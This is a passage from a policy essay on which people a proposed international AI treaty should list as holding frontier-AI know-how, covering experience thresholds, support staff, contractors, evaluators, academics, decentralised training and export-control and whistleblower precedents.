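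A sample of eight firms, most of which wanted the work, can show that the sector has capable people, but not how many. A work trial would also be useless for a treaty list, since anyone who wanted to stay off the list could do badly on purpose. Even the very competent consultancies preferred to have a senior outside researcher set the goals and direct the research, which matters for the threshold because doing difficult technical work is different from leading it. Unlike a coding test, a leadership test would distinguish the two.

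### "Sub-150"

The lowest well-known estimate of how many people could lead frontier work is "sub-150", from David Luan, who headed Amazon's artificial general intelligence laboratory in 2025. The figure is given in a note under *Article IX* in the online version of the MIRI treaty, and it counts only people Luan would trust with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model.

Luan was in a good position to judge. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he was an early research leader at OpenAI, helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and co-founded the AI company Adept before moving to Amazon. The criterion also makes sense because a secret project would have to trust its research leads with very scarce chips.

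Still, the number is one person's impression and isn't based on a list of names. Luan probably knows the American companies best and could easily have overlooked good people at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Trust also depends on more than skill. An executive might not trust a brilliant researcher who ignores budgets, but a state with no better candidate would hire that researcher anyway. The estimate covers only people who could be in charge, so it doesn't conflict with Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers.

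Luan's account of how good models get made is another reason not to treat 150 as a ceiling. In the same interview, which The Verge published as *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he says that a frontier laboratory's job is to build a "factory" that keeps producing better models. If so, much of the ability belongs to the organisation, including its tools and habits, and a person who excelled inside the factory might do less well without it. A state that copied the factory might also manage with leads whom Luan would not have trusted.

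### How a test of weapons experience failed

In the 1990s, governments had to decide which former Soviet scientists knew enough about weapons to be worth paying to do other work. The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, supplemented their salaries while they did civilian research. It sorted participants into three categories: those with direct experience of weapons of mass destruction, those with indirect experience with the underlying technologies, and those with neither.

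*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these, 3,472 (54%) had not claimed any weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals.

Some participants may have had experience that they did not declare. Officials at one American laboratory defended a project in which most participants appeared unqualified, saying that the participants were under instructions not to discuss weapons work. GAO doubted this, because nothing had prevented the same people from declaring their backgrounds to the organisation that paid them. Birth dates are harder to dispute, and they show that at least 972 participants (15%) were too young to have plausibly worked on Soviet weapons.

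The department's own guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Much of the failure had little to do with lying, since staff at the American laboratories that ran the projects didn't agree on what the rule was. Some aimed for 50%, one for 55%, and one official had never heard of a minimum. Senior staff at Lawrence Livermore thought experience shouldn't matter, because older scientists could pass their knowledge to younger ones.

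Checks on experience were also weak. Scientists declared their own experience, and their institute's director and then a ministry certified it. The department described up to ten stages of review, but hardly any of the reviewers had independent information. The Russian government refused to provide résumés to the International Science and Technology Center, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for monitoring AI researchers. The center told GAO that it could not verify backgrounds and relied on the institutes. Project lists also changed after approval. One project proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152, and GAO found no evidence in the files that the department had reviewed the extra names.

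The Energy Department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations and said it was already making changes. It rejected the call to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO replied that those assessments, from 2004 and 2006, covered the department's wider work with weapons scientists and were out of date. The department's targets relied on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 at-risk experts, although it had acknowledged in 2006 that the number was nearer 35,000.

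Under an AI treaty, the engineer, the employer and the government may all prefer a shorter list, whereas the Soviet scientists' institutes had money to gain from including people. If all three sign the same false statement, the additional signatures add no evidence. Missing records would also have to count against the developer, unlike in the American programme, where Russia withheld résumés and its scientists still got paid.

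### A draft threshold and four careers

A treaty that took effect on 1 July 2027 might say:

> A person meets the experience threshold if, since 1 July 2024, they have had authority for at least 30 days to change or stop a qualifying training run, or a main part of one. To qualify, a pretraining run must have used at least 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it began in 2024, 5 × 10²⁴ if it began in 2025, or 10²⁵ if it began later. A post-training run qualifies at a tenth of these figures. The developer must use its job permissions, code approvals and on-call records to show who had this authority. If it cannot, everyone who did technical work on the run meets the threshold.

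The figures are placeholders. They rise more slowly than the size of the largest training runs, so that one very large model doesn't remove everyone else from the list. Four invented careers show how the clause would work.

An infrastructure engineer spent most of 2026 keeping a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run going on 60,000 chips. They have published nothing, and a CV search like the consultancy study's might reject them because they have never designed a model. But the on-call records show that they could stop and restart the run, so they easily meet the threshold.

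A researcher at the same company has their name on five model reports and earns more than the engineer. They design tests, send the results to the training team and have never had permission to change a run. They don't meet the threshold, and a secret project could replace them fairly quickly. A list based on credits or pay would probably have included them. (They might still belong on a separate list of witnesses.)

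The third person led pretraining at a start-up that trained an unusually efficient model in autumn 2024, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company closed the next year and deleted its logs, and the former lead now teaches mathematics. The run qualifies under the 2024 figure, although it would have been too small in 2026. The cloud provider's invoices can prove the run's size but not who was in charge of it, so all twelve of the start-up's technical staff go on the list. That is harsh on a data engineer who was there for two months, so the clause should let people show that they were not in charge, for example with old emails or statements from colleagues.

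The last person is the hardest to classify. In early 2027 they downloaded a large open model and used 3 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to make it much better at AI research. The post-training threshold for that year is 10²⁴, so they stay off the list, even though the leaders of a secret project with plenty of chips might want them more than anyone else here. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²³ would include them, along with many people who used as much computation to build customer service bots. It would be better to keep the threshold at 10²⁴ and let inspectors add a few people below it based on nominations and published results, with a right of appeal.

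## Should managers, support staff, contractors and vendors be listed?

Most people who work at or for an AI company can't change or stop a training run, so they would fall below an experience threshold. If a clause covered everyone who works "on" a run, it would still be unclear whether it included the guard at the data centre, the buyer who ordered the chips and the cloud company's engineers. Some of these people could tell inspectors a great deal, but few have skills that a secret project would struggle to find elsewhere.

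Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of violation and suggest which staff would have information about each. The table lists their suggestions for people outside the technical team.

| Violation | Who would probably know |
| --- | --- |
| False claims about a declared project | Executives, top advisers and lower-level managers who order or coordinate the violation |
| Undeclared work on a known computing cluster | The same people, plus the staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
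| A hidden data centre | Those who order or coordinate it; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

Most support staff appear only in the last row of the table, where a list can't include them because the site is undeclared. Naming the guards at declared sites would help only indirectly, for example if one saw servers leaving for an unknown address. Suppliers are more useful to list, because a company that sells chips or electrical transformers is usually easy to find even when its customer is hiding.

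### Managers and office staff

A research manager who decides on a model's design, or can order a run to stop, has the experience a secret project would want, even if they no longer write code. A chief executive usually doesn't. A state can appoint an official to run its secret project, which has no investors to persuade and no products to sell. (Some executives are also leading researchers, and should go on the list for that work.)

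Executives know more than almost anyone about a possible violation, because a large training run needs many chips that someone has to take away from other work. But an executive who knows about a violation may well have ordered it, and would then be unlikely to report it. Middle managers are often better to interview, because they see budgets and staff move and may have had no say in the decision. Both groups are small enough for a treaty to name them.

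Finance and procurement staff have almost no relevant know-how. Every government employs accountants, and most can find someone to buy equipment discreetly. These staff could still be excellent witnesses to a hidden data centre, because someone has to process the payments for its chips and electricity. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips but has paid for 13,000. The clerk who processed the invoices may not know that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, in private and under supervision. The clerk could then notice that 3,000 chips were missing from the declaration, without knowing what they were for.

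Inspectors could also audit the accounts. A company can forge documents, but Baker and colleagues point out that this is harder when employees have a safe way to report it. The finance chief and the head of procurement are worth listing by name, since they see most of the payments. For everyone else in those departments, a headcount is enough, as long as inspectors may ask to speak to any of them.

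### People at the data centre

Guards, cleaners and electricians couldn't help a secret project train a model, but they do notice physical things. A guard sees what leaves the building, and an electrician knows that a hall full of idle servers shouldn't need much cooling. Neither can tell, though, whether a busy server is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The names of support staff, contractors and vendors would be useful to a foreign government trying to get into the building where they work, which is a good reason to leave them out of a declaration. Inspectors could instead choose people from the shift register when they visit. The UN's inspectors made a similar concession when they let Iraq leave ordinary workers off its list of personnel.

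Data-centre technicians are better witnesses than guards because they can often tell when 500 machines have been moved elsewhere. A list of people with know-how should leave out these technicians but include the engineer who designed the cluster's network and got it working, even if the company counts that engineer as operations staff.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to reach employees like these without exposing those who report violations. The company would regularly send staff to a nearby office that the verifying body has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal whether a technician had reported a violation. The company would need to know who was working at the site, but it wouldn't have to give a foreign government a permanent list.

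### Contractors and vendors

An inspector who knows that someone is a contractor knows how the company pays them but very little about what they do. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the Californian law by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that frontier companies hire contractors to test models for safety and even to manage people. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so a treaty that exempted them could leave out more than half the people who work for a developer.

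It makes more sense to judge contractors by their work than by their employer. Someone who spends six months repairing the training software has the same know-how and sees the same things whether a staffing agency or the developer pays them. A temporary worker may be less loyal to the company than an employee, but the company can usually dismiss a temporary worker more easily.

Data-labelling firms supply people who write example answers, rate a model's responses or set problems for it to solve. Labellers often don't know which company will use their work, so few would notice a forbidden project. A secret project could also replace even highly qualified labellers with other experts, or train on solutions written by other AI models. The firm's account managers know more, including who ordered the work and how much of it. An order for 50,000 difficult programming tasks would look strange from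 a company that had supposedly stopped training. The developer should declare the firm and the size of the contract, and leave out the individual labellers.

Cloud providers are a more serious gap. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the GPT-4 report, which separately thanks Microsoft Azure for helping to design and manage infrastructure. Azure's engineers don't appear to be among the 287. Some of them presumably knew how to build and run one of the largest clusters of its time, and such experience is among the hardest for a secret project to replace. A know-how list should cover them on the same terms as OpenAI's engineers.

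A cloud provider also keeps its own record of how many chips a customer rented. Inspectors can compare that record with what the developer reported, and may want to talk to the staff who planned the capacity or sent the bills. But they can't talk to everyone, because Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees, and most of them have nothing to do with training AI models.

The problem is even larger at chip suppliers. Scher and colleagues add up the workforces of ten hardware companies and get 896,000 people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They think monitoring the companies instead could work, because a small group of rogue engineers would find it very hard to set up a chip factory without the rest of the industry. The most useful witnesses are probably the people who sell, deliver and install the chips, and the company can identify them when inspectors ask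 about a particular shipment.

Hardware security researchers might belong on a know-how list if a treaty relied on monitoring devices in or around AI chips, because a violator would need people who could defeat those devices. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200. They are few enough that inspectors could offer most of them a private conversation. A treaty without such devices would have little reason to list them.

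Specialist builders can be good witnesses too. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre under the sea. The state might need to hire one of the few companies that have built an undersea data centre before, and inspectors could ask those companies what they were working on.

### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

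These six people would be very good witnesses. Like the company's own evaluators, they see models early, but they don't depend on Anthropic for promotion. However, six people can't follow everything at a large company, and the company could deceive them by keeping a project on systems they never use.

A treaty should name outside evaluators with unusually broad access for as long as they have it, because inspectors would want to speak to them early. It doesn't need to track them after they change jobs. The case for listing them as experts is weaker, as it is for a company's own evaluators. Over several years they might learn much of how a model is trained, but without authority to change a training run they would still fall below the experience threshold.

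### How existing rules draw the line

Most export controls apply to goods or technology. Section 744.6 of the American export regulations applies to what "US persons" do, a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country. It can cover their help with a weapons programme even when no American-controlled product is involved, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls.)

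US persons need a licence to "support" certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence work. The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work. Its examples include financing, storage and freight forwarding. Almost anyone at a vendor could fall under that definition if they knew their work might help such a programme or intelligence work.

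For advanced chip-making in China, the rule covers far fewer people, namely those who authorise the shipment of certain equipment or materials, deliver them or service them. The Bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (October 2022) explained that these controls do not cover "administrative or clerical activities", such as arranging for shipment or preparing financial documents. A manager who approves the delivery of an etching machine may therefore need a licence, and so may the engineer who repairs it, but the assistant who books the lorry doesn't. If the lorry were carrying parts for a missile programme, the assistant could need a licence too, because the clerical exclusion does not apply to the weapons rules.

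An AI treaty could make the same distinction between a broad prohibition and a duty that applies to fewer people. The MIRI draft's ban on assisting prohibited research is already broad and covers "procuring, hosting, supervising". In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three states would be responsible for stopping their part of it. A treaty could forbid procurement officers to buy chips for banned projects without listing every procurement officer.

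The American guidance excluded clerical staff "absent evidence of knowledge of a violation by those persons". The Bureau later moved the exclusion into the regulation but left out this condition. A treaty should include it, because an assistant who knows that a lorry is going to a secret data centre has information that inspectors need, and shouldn't be able to avoid their questions by citing their job description.

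The Bureau did not post its explanation until 28 October, 16 days after the restrictions on US persons took effect. ArentFox Schiff, an American law firm, complained in *Just the Facts* that companies could have used this information from the start. A treaty that left its clerical exclusion for later would create the same uncertainty in every country that signed it.

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on counts for most staff. Its members are supposed to exchange information by 15 April each year, according to the United Nations' *How to submit*. The exchange is meant to give them less reason to suspect each other of secret weapons work. The United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* call for the number of scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff at the main facilities in a biological defence programme. They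 also include the question, "Are contractor staff working in the facility? If so, provide an approximate number."

States do not have to list staff on the forms, but they are asked to list the facility's publications from the past year, with their authors. Other countries therefore learn the names of many scientists but very few guards. States must also say what share of the programme's money goes to contractors and other outside facilities. This figure helps reveal a programme that employs 40 people itself and pays outside companies to do most of the research.

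California's SB 53 and the MIRI draft both have rules to protect people who report problems, but SB 53's are much narrower. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. When no law has been broken, it protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include only a few members of a safety team, or everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. The courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

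SB 53 does not protect contractors unless a court accepts that someone on a long, full-time contract is really an employee. It does not protect outside evaluators either, so it would probably not cover the METR staff at Anthropic. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators narrowed the wording in early September 2025, shortly before the bill became law.

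The MIRI draft protects "Covered Whistleblowers", who include "employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers, and other persons with material information". It also protects relatives and close associates who help a whistleblower or are at risk because of what the whistleblower reported. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop whistleblowers from speaking to the verifying body.

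A definition that covers everyone who might come across useful information would be a bad basis for a declaration, because nobody can list all those people in advance. It works well for protecting people who report information, since they don't have to show that they qualify until they have something to report. A treaty can therefore protect clerks, guards and data labellers without requiring their names to be sent abroad.

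### Headcounts, vendor rosters and signed statements

Headcounts suit large groups whose members are easy to replace. A developer could report how many technicians, guards, buyers and contractors work at each covered site, using fixed definitions. Inspectors could then compare the figures with the size of the building, other sites and the previous year. They would ask for an explanation if a developer claimed to have shut down half the servers at a data centre but employed twice as many technicians there.

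An AI treaty would have to be stricter than the biological forms, which nobody checks through regular inspections. Inspectors should be able to count the people on a shift and compare the total with the badge records. The treaty would also need a broader definition of staff than the biological forms, whose instructions include people on full-time contracts of more than six months in the staff total. A developer could keep contractors out of such a total by giving them consecutive five-month contracts, so it should report everyone who worked at the site during the year and how many days they worked.

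Even an accurate count won't show that one person has replaced another. A vendor might send 20 engineers to a site every month, three of them new each time. Inspectors would need a roster to identify the new ones.

A treaty could require developers to keep a roster of all vendor staff who enter a covered site or have remote access to its computers. It would list each person's name and employer, the dates, and the work they did. The developer would hold the roster, and inspectors could ask for the entries for a particular building or month. Scher proposes a similar arrangement for meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work. This kind of arrangement would be easier to set up than permanent auditors, but would provide weaker evidence.

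The main danger is that the developer rewrites the roster before inspectors ask for it. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed record for software code, and the same method would work here. Each week the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the roster and send only the fingerprint to the verifying body. The fingerprint would reveal no names, but even a small change to the roster would produce a different one. If inspectors asked for the roster for March, they could check that it matched the fingerprints sent that month.

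This wouldn't stop a developer from leaving someone out in the first place. Vendors should keep their own records of whom they sent, and inspectors should compare those records with the developer's roster. If a cloud provider's records show 14 engineers working on a cluster and the developer's roster lists nine, someone has to account for the other five. The comparison is useless if a government has ordered both companies to lie, though more people would then know about the lie and might reveal it.

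Signed statements make particular people answerable for these records. Scher models the attestations by employees from different divisions on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports each quarter, and they can face criminal penalties for false statements.

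Each person should certify only what they are in a position to know. A finance chief can state that the company hasn't paid for an undeclared data centre, but can't judge whether a training method is new. The head of infrastructure could certify that the declaration includes everyone with control over a large training run, including contractors. The head of security could certify that the vendor list is complete. An executive who might go to prison for a false statement will probably want written assurances from the managers below them, which makes it more likely that somebody checks.

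Scher expects these statements to be cheap but ineffective against a very competent violator. They rely on the home state to prosecute, which it wouldn't do if it had ordered the violation. At an established company, they would at least stop executives from claiming that nobody had told them. The declaration would need to name the signatories, but there might be only five or ten at each company.

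### Moving core staff into exempt jobs

Looser listing rules for support staff and contractors give companies an obvious way to cheat. A developer that wanted to hide a pretraining engineer could call them a support technician or ask a staffing agency to employ them. It could also move a whole team into a new firm and buy back their work as consulting services. If the declaration covered only the developer's own research staff, it would omit all of these people even though they were still doing the same work.

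The best answer is to define coverage by what people can do on a training run, as with job titles, and to add the words "whoever employs or pays them". The engineer at the staffing agency would stay on the list because they would still need to log in and do the work. Section 744.6 already takes roughly this approach, since being a freelancer makes no difference to whether someone needs a licence. A US freelancer may work on chip-making equipment in China for an American company without a licence, but may need one to do the same work for a company based elsewhere.

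The duties that qualify someone for listing have to be specific. SB 53 defines its covered employees by their duties, but "addressing risk" is so vague that lawyers can't tell whom it includes. It is much easier to establish whether someone has serviced a machine or approved a code change. SB 53 also applies its test only to employees, so a company can remove someone from the protected group by making them a contractor.

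Inspectors would still have to check that people do their stated jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at publications and social media, asking whether a person knows what someone in their role should know, and comparing the number of people in a role with the usual number. Someone presented as an electrician who had written three papers on reinforcement learning and couldn't explain a circuit breaker would fail an interview. A site with two small halls and 300 cleaners would also attract attention. If the company sent impostors to be interviewed, any one of them could expose the others.

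A company could get around a test based on duties by having one person decide on changes and another enter them. A senior engineer at a consultancy might tell a junior employee what to change, so that only the junior's name appeared in the records. Inspectors could ask the junior to explain the change, and follow up if the explanation was poor. A company could manage this with one adviser, but it would be much harder with a team of 50 during a training run that fails several times a day, because the people who understand the problem need direct access to fix it.

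Ordinary job changes would probably cause more errors in the roster than deliberate fraud. A contractor who joins to rate a model's answers may be designing its reinforcement learning tasks a year later, without anyone updating the paperwork. The roster should record each person's current work, and the executives' quarterly statement would give the company a regular deadline for correcting it.

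## Should academics and open-source developers be listed?

A rule based on work for a declared developer would leave out most academics and open-source developers, who publish code or models for anyone to use and change. A professor may never have worked on a large training run, and a volunteer may maintain software that such runs depend on without a contract with anyone. The argument for listing them is that their ideas could make a forbidden project cheaper or easier to hide.

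### Innovations from small clusters

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much hardware it takes to develop such ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some that the companies had carried over from earlier models. For each, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the computation in its experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

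This is the source of the figure Scher cites, that eight or fewer H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations. About half also needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The team that invented the transformer used one machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, those chips together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

These figures probably understate the computing resources needed. As Barnett points out, papers rarely report failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often doesn't test it at scale. The study also leaves out post-training and whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. The hardware figure is also uncertain because the appendix gives hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. About 14 of those fit within eight H100s. If the other 13 all needed more, the share of all 36 that fit would be 39%.

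A small cluster can also belong to a company. Barnett credits companies with 29 of the 36 innovations in the appendix and universities with the other 7. Companies also produced nine of the 14 that needed little hardware. The academic contributions still matter. They include AdamW, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that both Meta and DeepSeek used, and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations.

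The two most recent academic innovations in the catalogue were also the most computationally demanding. One, from 2023, used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s, and the other, from 2024, took about 10²³ FLOP. Across the catalogue, hardware use roughly doubled each year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which few professors have. But a treaty that restricted computation could reverse the trend by giving researchers a reason to look for ideas they can test with little compute.

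Good algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama 3.1 model that was no better took 30.8 million on faster chips. It attributes part of the difference to multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. DeepSeek developed that method, and Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100s would need about 18 months for that, so a professor would have struggled to develop the method, even though it is easy to read about.

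### Training over the internet

Open-source developers also work on decentralised training, which spreads one training run over computers in many places. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on these methods if the methods made it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies would be declared developers anyway, so the communities are the difficult cases.

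In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a training run that anyone could join. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and each held only part of the model. By the usual rule of thumb, the run used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft.

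A larger example is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and software scored their contributions to decide which to use. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of what the MIRI draft would allow.

No state could keep an accurate list of the people taking part in runs like these. Machines joined or left the Agora run about 32 times a day, and the number of machines doesn't show how many people own them. Participants may live in any country, and their chips can be used without anyone knowing their real names.

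The organisers are much easier to find. The Agora paper names 12 authors, and their company, Pluralis Research, operates the service that admits machines to the run. *Covenant-72B* has nine authors, two of them from the Canadian AI institute Mila. If a run is large enough for a state to declare, it makes sense to list the people who design and operate the network, as with any other declared project.

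Chip controls would also apply to some participants. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so a single participant's machine would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Most owners of the consumer chips in the Agora run would be far below that limit.

For now, these networks are a poor way to build a frontier model. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. The gap is shrinking, because the biggest decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year and the biggest ordinary ones fivefold, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade. They could break a treaty much sooner,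 since a run a little more than twice the size of Covenant-72B would be banned under the MIRI draft.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Academics would be less important to a secret project if small experiments couldn't show which ideas matter. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated this by training small models with and without well-known innovations and measuring how much computation each innovation saved in reaching the same performance. Most saved less than half of the computation, and the benefit was about the same at every model size they tested.

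Two changes followed a different pattern. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the size of notable models in 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350 times. The other change was a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more data. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

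The estimate of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would change the estimate a lot. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. But its main finding matches what practitioners say about ideas that look good in small tests and then disappoint.

Someone with eight chips can still have an important idea. The transformer is the best example of an innovation that becomes more valuable with scale, and its inventors needed very little hardware. They worked at Google, which could afford to find out how valuable it was, but a professor with the same idea might publish it without knowing its value.

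A secret project would usually gain more from a professor's idea than from recruiting the professor, and it could get the idea from the paper. It would then need people who could make the idea work on thousands of chips, and those people should already be on the list. Reviewing sensitive papers before publication, one of the mechanisms in Scher, therefore addresses more of the problem than listing their authors would, but it doesn't help if a professor joins a secret project and stops publishing.

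Few academics have the other kind of know-how, which comes from running very large models. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable even to reproduce companies' claims about frontier systems. The university team behind K2-Horizon is an exception, but even its largest run fell well short of the sample experience threshold for 2026.

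### Academic freedom

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of the sciences. Marciniak notes that the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. If the EU implemented a treaty, a listed professor could argue in court that compulsory interviews with foreign officials violate this freedom. A government may limit Charter rights for a good enough reason, but it would have to show that listing the professor was necessary and proportionate, which would be hard if the only evidence was a paper on efficient training.

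Listing people by subject would also discourage research that the treaty permits. A doctoral student choosing between two topics would have a reason to avoid the one that brings inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can redefine restricted research, so a professor could be listed without changing their work. Researchers who care about the law and their careers would be the most likely to leave the field, while ideologically motivated ones might stay. Universities would be less able to study AI cheaply, and therefore less able to check what companies say about their models.

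American policy has tried to protect academic research from controls like these. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories. This means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control, the funding agency is supposed to classify the work, and to consider doing so before awarding the money. Otherwise the government may not restrict the research or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

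The directive cites a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities and open publication. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes academics' relief at the directive but warns that its wording left a loophole. The exception for statutes leaves the government some room to impose restrictions, because export controls are based on statutes.

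Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that the directive is meant to keep fundamental research free of "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Research doesn't qualify for the exclusion if its terms restrict publication or the participation of foreign nationals. A university can usually check this by reading the contract, without judging how talented or dangerous the professor is.

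An AI treaty couldn't use the 1985 definition of fundamental research to decide what research is legal. The definition would cover published work on a much cheaper way to train a frontier model, which is the kind of result the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. The Corson panel found that universities contributed little to Soviet acquisition of American technology, but universities produced 7 of the 36 AI innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The fundamental research exclusion is a better model for deciding whom to list, because it depends on the conditions under which someone works.

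### The Roth case

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, violated U.S. export controls. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), he was a consultant to a small company that had an Air Force contract to develop a way of controlling military drones in flight with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The contract made much of the project's data subject to export controls and barred foreign nationals from the work.

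Roth wanted two of his graduate students on the project, one American and one Chinese. The company at first gave the controlled data only to the American, but the Chinese student eventually saw its weekly reports. An Iranian student had access to equipment built to test the devices. In 2006 Roth took project files on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him not to. A jury convicted him on every count, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

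Roth had told the university that the subject of the research was already public. On appeal he argued that his part of the project was not military because the next tests would use commercially available aircraft. The court ruled that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the items were on the list of controlled military goods.

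Roth was free to publish about plasma in general, as he had for years. His legal duties came from a particular project, and he had signed a subcontract acknowledging them. A treaty could treat AI academics the same way. A professor who agreed to help with a declared training run would receive written notice and go on the list, even if the work was only small experiments in a university laboratory. Colleagues who worked on similar questions independently would not be listed.

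The case also shows how technology controls can treat students differently because of their citizenship. The American and Chinese students worked for the same professor, but only one of them was supposed to see the data, mainly because of citizenship. An AI treaty has less reason to make this distinction, since it would forbid the same research to everyone. But an official told to find "high-risk" academics might still start with the foreign ones. A Chinese student in America might also worry about interviews with officials from both countries. The treaty should prohibit listing anyone because of their nationality, and inspectors should ask for an explanation if a university's list has a far higher share of foreigners than the team that did the work.

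### Four rules and three people

The table shows whether three people would be listed under four possible rules. The first is a professor who studies training methods on eight H100s. The second is a doctoral student who spends six months at a declared developer helping with reinforcement learning. The third works at a bank and, under a pseudonym, maintains free software for dividing a training run among many chips.

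| Rule | Professor | Student | Volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exemption for academics and volunteers | No | No, even during the internship | No |
| Listing by research topic | Yes | Yes, and for as long as they study the topic | Probably, if the state can identify them |
| Listing by access to compute (more than 16 H100s) | No | Yes, until the access ends | No |
| Listing only after work for a declared developer | No, unless they also advise one | Yes, and for a fixed period afterwards | No, unless a developer brings them into a run |

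A full exemption is simple and best protects academic freedom. But a student working alongside a developer's employees would stay off the list while doing the same work. A developer could also exploit the exemption by moving a team into a joint institute with a university, just as it could move a team to exploit an exemption for safety staff.

Listing by topic is the only rule in the table that covers the professor, and it might also reach someone working on an entirely new approach to AI. But it would list most of a field whose main conferences attract tens of thousands of people. The volunteer would be a particular problem. Software that divides training among chips is close to what the MIRI draft restricts, but a state can't declare someone it can't identify, so an honest government could look as if it were hiding people.

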